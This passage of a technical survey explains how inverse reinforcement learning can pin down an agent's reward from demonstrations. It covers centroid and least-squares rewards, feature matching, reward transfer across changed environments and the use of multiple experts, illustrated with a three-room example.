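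To remove this imbalance between policies, Lazzati and Metelli limit the value of each state and the penalty for each action, instead of limiting the rewards directly. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, every deterministic policy then receives an equal share of the rewards, provided that the range of penalties is the same for every policy and the range of values is adjusted for how much each policy stretches volumes.

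After a shift and a rescaling, the mean of the remaining rewards, their centroid, is then 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for every other action in the states the demonstrator visits. This is because the values range symmetrically around zero, so the shaping term averages to zero, and the average penalty is the same for every action the demonstrator avoids. For "always go to A" in all three rooms, choosing A earns 1 and choosing B or C earns 0.

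For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the centroid is proportional to log π(a | s), the solution with zero potentials. For the noisy demonstrator, this gives rewards of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 for choosing A, B and C. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the centroid is the logarithm of the ratio between each action's probability and the largest action probability in that state, which gives 0, −1.25 and −1.95.

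These formulas need no transition probabilities and no random walk. For a deterministic policy, the observer can compute the exact centroid once the trajectories include every state the demonstrator visits. With 100 such states, the rarest appearing in one trajectory out of ten, 76 trajectories are enough for 95 per cent confidence. For a soft-optimal policy, the observer must also estimate probabilities. For the noisy demonstrator, the paper's bound is about 690,000 trajectories for an error of at most 0.1 with the same confidence. This bound is very cautious, since about 900 visits to a room would bring the standard error for its rarest choice down to 0.1.

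The centroid rewards the agent for repeating the expert's actions, whatever the expert wanted to achieve. In the simulations, the expert moved right for a few steps on a 10 × 10 grid and stopped. In the new environment, every arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction, but the agent trained on the centroid still tried to replay the expert's actions. If the expert had wanted to reach a cell on the right, it would have used the opposite arrow there.

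The prior is also unbiased only in the environment that produced the demonstrations, and it may favour some policies in another. Lazzati and Metelli don't claim that real experts draw their rewards from this prior. They use it as a compromise between trusting an arbitrary solution and guarding against the worst one.

### The least-squares reward

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* also starts from σ log π(a | s), but then chooses the potentials that minimize the average squared reward, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action in the long run. The rewards that fit form a flat space, and a squared distance has only one minimum over a flat space, so the output is unique.

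In the three rooms, the noisy demonstrator's current room and next choice are independent, which makes the minimum easy to find. If ℓ(room) is the logarithm of the probability of choosing a room, minus its average, then

r(s, a) = 0.497 ℓ(s) + 0.552 ℓ(a)

where s is the current room and a is the chosen one. Staying in A earns 0.47, moving from A to C earns −0.61, and staying in C earns −1.57. The rule divides the agent's preferences almost equally between being in a room and choosing it. This division keeps the average squared reward down to 0.27, compared with 0.49 if only the choice matters and 0.61 if only the current room does, after subtracting the mean from each.

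Nothing in the behaviour favours an equal division. If the agent's true reward depends only on its current room, the method will return the wrong reward even with perfect data. Belomestny and colleagues similarly note that their method selects one of the compatible rewards without removing the ambiguity.

A fixed target lets them measure how fast the estimate converges. If states have d continuous dimensions and the soft Q-function has smoothness β, the squared error after N observations falls roughly as N^(−2β/(d + 2β)). With β = 1, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data when d = 2 and about 64 times as much when d = 10. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on N for the case where the potential is known, so no method can do much better in general.

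### Few changes and few features

Shehab and colleagues study soft-optimal agents with a fixed deadline and a reward that may change over time. Each step then has its own potentials, which adds many free directions. Their first rule picks a sequence of rewards that changes as few times as possible.

The algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It finds the longest final interval that one constant reward can explain, fixes that reward, and repeats the search backwards from the start of that interval. Shehab and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest number of reward changes in polynomial time. The proof requires that choosing a reward for a later interval never prevents a constant reward from explaining an earlier one. Their argument adjusts only the last reward of the interval, so the reward would no longer be constant, but adding the same shaping term at every step fixes this.

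If the noisy demonstrator makes several moves with the same probabilities, the rule finds no changes and recovers the same rewards as the centroid, log π(a | s), up to a constant. Suppose instead that it makes only two moves, choosing A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the first and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on the second. A reward that stays the same over time explains both moves, even though the demonstrator's preferences seem to have changed. Under this reward, the demonstrator earns 2.16, 0 or −2.16 for being in A, B or C, plus −2.30, −1.61 or −0.36 for choosing A, B or C. It favors A on the first move because of the reward for being there, and on the second move only the reward for the choice matters. The rule would therefore report no change even if the demonstrator's preferences had reversed.

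When a change is unavoidable, many rewards may still have the smallest possible number of changes. For example, if a two-step policy needs one change, the potentials of both steps can still be chosen freely.

The experiments used a 5 × 5 grid with a deadline of 50 steps and five changes at random times. The last column of the table shows how well the recovered intervals matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing averages 0.

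| Number of trajectories | Average number of changes found | Match with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With less data, more rewards are compatible with the uncertain policy, so the rule picks a simpler reward than the true one. Even in a world of 25 cells, finding all five changes took millions of trajectories.

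The second rule assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few features that the observer doesn't know. If we put the rewards for successive steps side by side in a matrix, the rank of the matrix is the number of features needed. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is the closest convex approximation to the rank under certain conditions.

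Shehab and colleagues tested this with two features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell, whose weights drifted at random. Different sets of features can produce the same rewards, so they aligned the recovered features with the true ones before plotting them. After alignment, the two sets looked almost identical. An observer who didn't know the true features couldn't do this alignment.

The recovered rewards also predicted behaviour on a grid with new barriers almost as well as the true reward did. The log-likelihood of the true agent's trajectories, where higher is better, was −1.252 under the recovered reward and −1.250 under the true one. An earlier method for rewards that change over time scored −1.355. Maximum entropy with a constant reward scored −1.324. It received the true features, but a constant reward cannot represent drifting weights.

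## Whether the remaining ambiguity matters, and how new environments reduce it

An observer who only wants to do as well as the demonstrator in the same environment doesn't need to know which of the remaining rewards is the true one. Abbeel and Ng showed that matching the demonstrator's average feature totals is enough. In a changed environment, matching those totals no longer works, and the choice between rewards can matter a lot.

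### When matching features is enough

Let f_π be the list of discounted feature totals that a policy π collects on average, and let f_E be the demonstrator's list. If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features with weights w, the return of π is w · f_π. The two returns therefore differ by

w · f_π − w · f_E = Σ wᵢ (f_π,ᵢ − f_E,ᵢ), summing over the features i

If every weight lies between −1 and 1, no term can be larger than the gap between the two totals for that feature. So if the absolute gaps add up to at most ε, then

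|w · f_π − w · f_E| ≤ ε

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the bound in this form. The bound holds for all such weights at once, so it holds for the true weights even if the observer never finds them.

Suppose the noisy demonstrator starts in A and the features indicate which of the three rooms it is in. Its discounted visits to A, B and C average 7.3, 1.8 and 0.9. A copy that chooses the rooms with probabilities 0.69, 0.2 and 0.11 averages 7.21, 1.8 and 0.99. The differences add up to 0.18, so the copy's return is at most 0.18 lower for any room rewards between −1 and 1. The loss reaches 0.18 when the reward is 1 for A and −1 for C.

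Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a matching policy by alternating two steps. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list of policies. When no weights give the demonstrator a noticeable margin, some mixture of the listed policies nearly matches the demonstrator's feature totals.

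Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate how many demonstrations this kind of matching needs. For d features with values between −1 and 1, and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, a shortfall of at most ε per step with probability 1 − δ requires

(32/ε²) log(2d/δ) trajectories

With three features, ε = 0.1, 95 per cent confidence and a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 15,300 trajectories of 42 steps each. Doubling the number of features adds only about 2,200 trajectories.

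The guarantee fails if the features can't express the true reward. With a single feature that marks A, a policy that chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 matches the noisy demonstrator exactly on that feature, but it chooses B half as often as the demonstrator does. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new environment, where the same policy may collect quite different feature totals.

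### A redirected door

Two rewards fit the noisy demonstrator's behaviour equally well. One gives 2.16, 0.77 and 0 for being in A, B and C, and the other gives 1.95, 0.69 and 0 for choosing them. Now suppose someone redirects the door to A, so that choosing A leads to C.

An agent rewarded for the room it is in is now equally likely to choose A and C, because both lead to the same room. Choosing B is still worth 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.69 more than choosing C, so B is exp(0.69) = 2 times as likely as C. This gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. An agent rewarded for the choice itself keeps its earlier probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

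Suppose the agent's true reward is for being in rooms, but the observer trains a new agent on the reward for choosing rooms, which reproduces the old behaviour exactly. Counting the entropy bonus, the new agent falls about 0.45 per step short of the best policy. An agent trained with no reward at all would pick doors uniformly at random and fall only about 0.06 per step short.

If A had been closed altogether, both rewards would still have made B twice as likely as C, because those doors lead to the same places as before. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, which cancels only if each move leads to the same place as before, or to places with the same average potential.

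### When a reward is certain to transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider all environments whose transition probabilities lie within some distance of the original ones, under any limits on costs. They prove that the rewards compatible with a soft-optimal demonstrator all lead to the same behaviour in all these environments if and only if they differ from the true reward by a constant. This holds however small the distance is, because there are always two sets of transition probabilities within it that together distinguish any rewards that differ by something other than a constant.

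Demonstrations from one environment therefore never guarantee this kind of transfer if there is more than one state and the reward can be any function of the state and action. Continuous states and actions don't remove the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, that one environment still determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations the agent has no chance of reaching.

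The transfer theorem requires identical behaviour, but a small difference may be harmless. If choosing A leads to C only one time in a hundred, the agent chooses A with probability 0.696 under the reward for being in rooms and 0.700 under the reward for choosing them. The danger comes from rewards with large potentials. If the observer had picked a reward with a potential of 1,000 in C and zero elsewhere, the same small change would make the agent choose A more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

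Someone who knows where they will use the reward does not need to identify it fully. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two soft-optimal experts in different environments is good enough for a given third environment when any reward change that leaves both experts' policies the same also leaves the soft-optimal policy in the third environment the same.

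They turn this into a rank test. A third environment adds a new block of rows to the matrix for the first two, along with n columns, one for each state's potential. If the rank also rises by n, a demonstrator in the third environment would provide no new information about the reward, so its behaviour is already predictable. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, some reward fits both experts but leads to a suboptimal policy in the third environment.

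### Locating a reward by offering choices

New environments also reduce the ambiguity, which is easiest to see with an exactly optimal demonstrator. If we close A to the agent that always goes there, and it goes to B instead, we learn that r(B) ≥ r(C), which rules out half of the remaining rewards.

We can then measure how good B is. Suppose every room now offers two options: a door to B, and a lift that goes to A with probability p and to C otherwise. The options are the same everywhere, so only the next room's reward matters, and the agent takes the door if

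r(B) ≥ p r(A) + (1 − p) r(C)

If A is strictly better than C, we can set r(A) = 1 and r(C) = 0 to fix the units. The agent takes the door only if r(B) is at least p. Suppose r(B) is 0.3. The agent then takes the lift when p = 0.5, the door when p = 0.25 and the lift when p = 0.375. These choices show that r(B) lies between 0.25 and 0.375. Each choice halves the interval, so after ten choices its width is 1/1,024, or about 0.001 of the gap between A and C.

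This depends on the agent making no mistakes. If it takes the wrong option at p = 0.5, every later interval excludes the true value, and a noisy agent is most likely to err when the two options are nearly equal. A soft-optimal agent requires a different method, because how often it chooses each option at a single p already reveals how far r(B) is from the value of the lift.

### Repeated tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extends the idea to many states at once. A person has a fixed, unknown reward θ(s) for each state, each task adds a known reward R(s), and the person always acts optimally for θ + R. In the paper's example, θ covers the principles of good driving, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and R rewards the car for parallel parking.

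Two versions of θ lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. The scale of θ is no longer arbitrary, because the known task rewards set its unit. One state is the reference, with θ = 0, and the other values lie between −1 and 1.

If the observer can choose the tasks, it can build a world where each state offers two actions, staying forever or moving to the reference state and remaining there. The person stays if θ(s) plus the task reward R(s) is positive. If θ(s) is 0.3, for example, the person stays when R(s) = 0, leaves when R(s) = −0.5 and stays when R(s) = −0.25, so the observer learns that θ(s) is between 0.25 and 0.5. The observer can run this search in all states at once, so ten tasks locate every θ(s) to within 0.001, however many states there are. The number of tasks grows only as log(1/ε) for an error of ε. Amin and colleagues note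 in a footnote that changing only the environment, with no task rewards, also works.

Usually the observer can't choose the tasks. In a second version, they arrive in any order, even a hostile one, and an artificial agent proposes a policy for each. The person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short by more than ε per step, which counts as a mistake. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out the candidates on one side of a plane through the centre, and the agent draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown values, the volume shrinks each time by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). Because candidates very close to the truth always survive, the number of mistakes can't exceed

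2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

For three rooms, with one as the reference, d is 2 and the limit is 76 mistakes at ε = 0.01. For a grid of 400 squares, the limit is about 2.9 million. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features instead, and three features lower the limit to 183 at the same accuracy. In the worst case, any algorithm makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

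This guarantee limits mistakes but does not ensure that the agent identifies θ. If the same task comes up every day, the agent copies the first demonstration and never errs again, but it learns nothing more about the person. The remaining ambiguity is harmless until an unfamiliar task causes a mistake, and that mistake reduces the ambiguity.

### Two environments or two discount factors

A soft-optimal demonstrator's policy gives equations for the reward, so many fewer environments are needed. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that two environments can determine a state-action reward up to a constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch write the reward in each environment as σ log π(a | s) plus a shaping term. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknown potentials per state, one for each environment. If the only shaping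 terms that the environments share are constants, these equations determine the potentials, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

The three rooms show how different the environments have to be. Redirecting A's door to C reveals the difference between the potentials of A and C, but leaves B's potential undetermined. Rotating the doors instead, so that choosing A leads to B, choosing B leads to C and choosing C leads to A, reveals the differences between all three potentials. If v is the unknown potential, the log-probability of each choice changes by 0.9 × (v(new destination) − v(old destination)), plus a constant that is the same for all three choices. The differences in v sum to zero across the three choices, so the average change in log-probability equals the constant, and subtracting it gives every difference in v. After the rotation, an agent that cares about being in rooms would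 choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

The rank condition requires the combined matrix to have rank 2n − 1, which is 5 for three rooms. The matrix has rank 5 when the doors rotate and rank 4 when only A's door moves. Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, the required value, every time. This was expected, because random transition probabilities rarely produce the coincidences that lower the rank.

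Their gridworld, a more realistic test, has 100 states and four directions of movement, and the agent sometimes lands on a random neighbouring square. When one expert has a 40 per cent chance of a random move and another has a 20 per cent chance, the condition holds, and the recovered reward matches the true one up to a constant.

Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. Suppose a second agent in the three rooms has a discount factor of 0.5. If it cares about being in rooms, its rewards arrive one step after its choices and count for less than the first agent's, so it chooses A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.18. If it cares about choosing rooms, its rewards arrive immediately, so the probabilities stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors suffice exactly when the differences between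 the actions' transition matrices, stacked vertically, have rank n − 1. Under the same condition, one expert is enough to determine a state-only reward, if such a reward exists. The three rooms and the gridworld both satisfy this condition.

When the policies are estimated, the two experts must differ substantially. In the three rooms, the difference between two potentials equals a change in log-odds divided by the difference between the discount factors. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the log-odds becomes an error of 0.025 in the potentials. With 0.9 and 0.89, it becomes an error of 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recommend checking the ratio of the largest to the second smallest singular value because a system can pass the rank test and still magnify small errors greatly.

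The observer also has to know the discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In their simplest domain, with two experts, every pair of discount factors tested produced a reward that fitted both policies perfectly and was unique up to a constant. About 40 per cent of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks.

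Adding a third expert resolved this in all three of Yao and colleagues' domains. When they searched the possible discount factors in steps of 0.01, only the true ones allowed any reward to fit. But more experts don't always help. In the three rooms with state-only rewards, choice probabilities depend only on the discount factor times the reward, so doubling every reward and halving every discount factor leaves those probabilities unchanged, no matter how many experts we observe.

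### Variables the agent can't influence

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. A reward for sunshine, which the agent can't influence, is a shaping term in every climate and at every discount factor, although the potential is different in each case. Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state evolves on its own, as the weather does, the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant.

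This ambiguity is harmless until a new environment gives the agent control. If one of the rooms had a switch for a sun lamp, we couldn't predict from the earlier demonstrations whether the agent would turn the lamp on.

An incorrect reward can still transfer to a new environment, as in Rolland and colleagues' windy gridworld. The wind pushes the agent one square in a random direction at each step, and each expert acts under a different distribution of wind directions. Adding experts reduced the ambiguity until there were four, after which more made no difference. The recovered reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it under a new wind distribution behaved like one trained on the true reward.

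They conjecture that the number four comes from the number of values the wind can take. This is plausible because the world's 400 states fit 100 squares with four wind directions each. Any distribution over four directions is a weighted sum of four independent ones, so a fifth expert's wind distribution would add essentially nothing new. In their investment model too, a reward recovered without features transfers to firms with much more volatile productivity.

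### Choosing which environments to observe

When demonstrations are hard to obtain, it helps to collect them where they are most informative. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks each further environment to reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove guarantees for transfer to any transition probabilities, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. They also report that the method needs significantly fewer demonstrations in experiments.

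Other agents can serve as the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a soft-optimal follower who responds to it, such as rangers who plan patrols and poachers who react to them. The follower's choices depend on its rewards averaged over the leader's strategy. If the rangers always patrol the north, the poachers' behaviour can't show how they would react to a patrol in the south.

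Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data on one fixed strategy lets the leader get close to its best result. Their algorithm varies the leader's strategy instead. With d features, the leader's shortfall after K interactions is roughly proportional to d/√K, and no method can improve the dependence on K by more than logarithmic factors.

### Features or environments

Features and new environments can both make a reward unique. A list of features requires no new demonstrations, but it adds an assumption about what the agent cares about. Sometimes the data can't contradict that assumption, as when we assume that choosing C earns nothing.

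A second environment requires more data, and the observer must also know its transition probabilities, but it makes the assumptions easier to check. In the three rooms with rotated doors, the nine equations determine only five quantities, so the two policies must satisfy four conditions for any reward to fit both. If they don't, either the two demonstrators have different rewards or the model of their behaviour is wrong.

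This check can fail when the demonstrator hasn't adapted to the new environment. Suppose the noisy demonstrator wants to be in A but hasn't noticed that the doors have moved. It still chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the reward for choosing rooms fits both environments perfectly. The evidence would seem conclusive, and the observer would wrongly infer that the demonstrator likes choosing A for its own sake.

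Suitable environments may also be unavailable. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt as its environment changes, an approach they consider especially relevant to economics. But some features of an environment, such as the Danish tax on new cars, barely change, and then the observer has to rely on assumptions about what the agent values.
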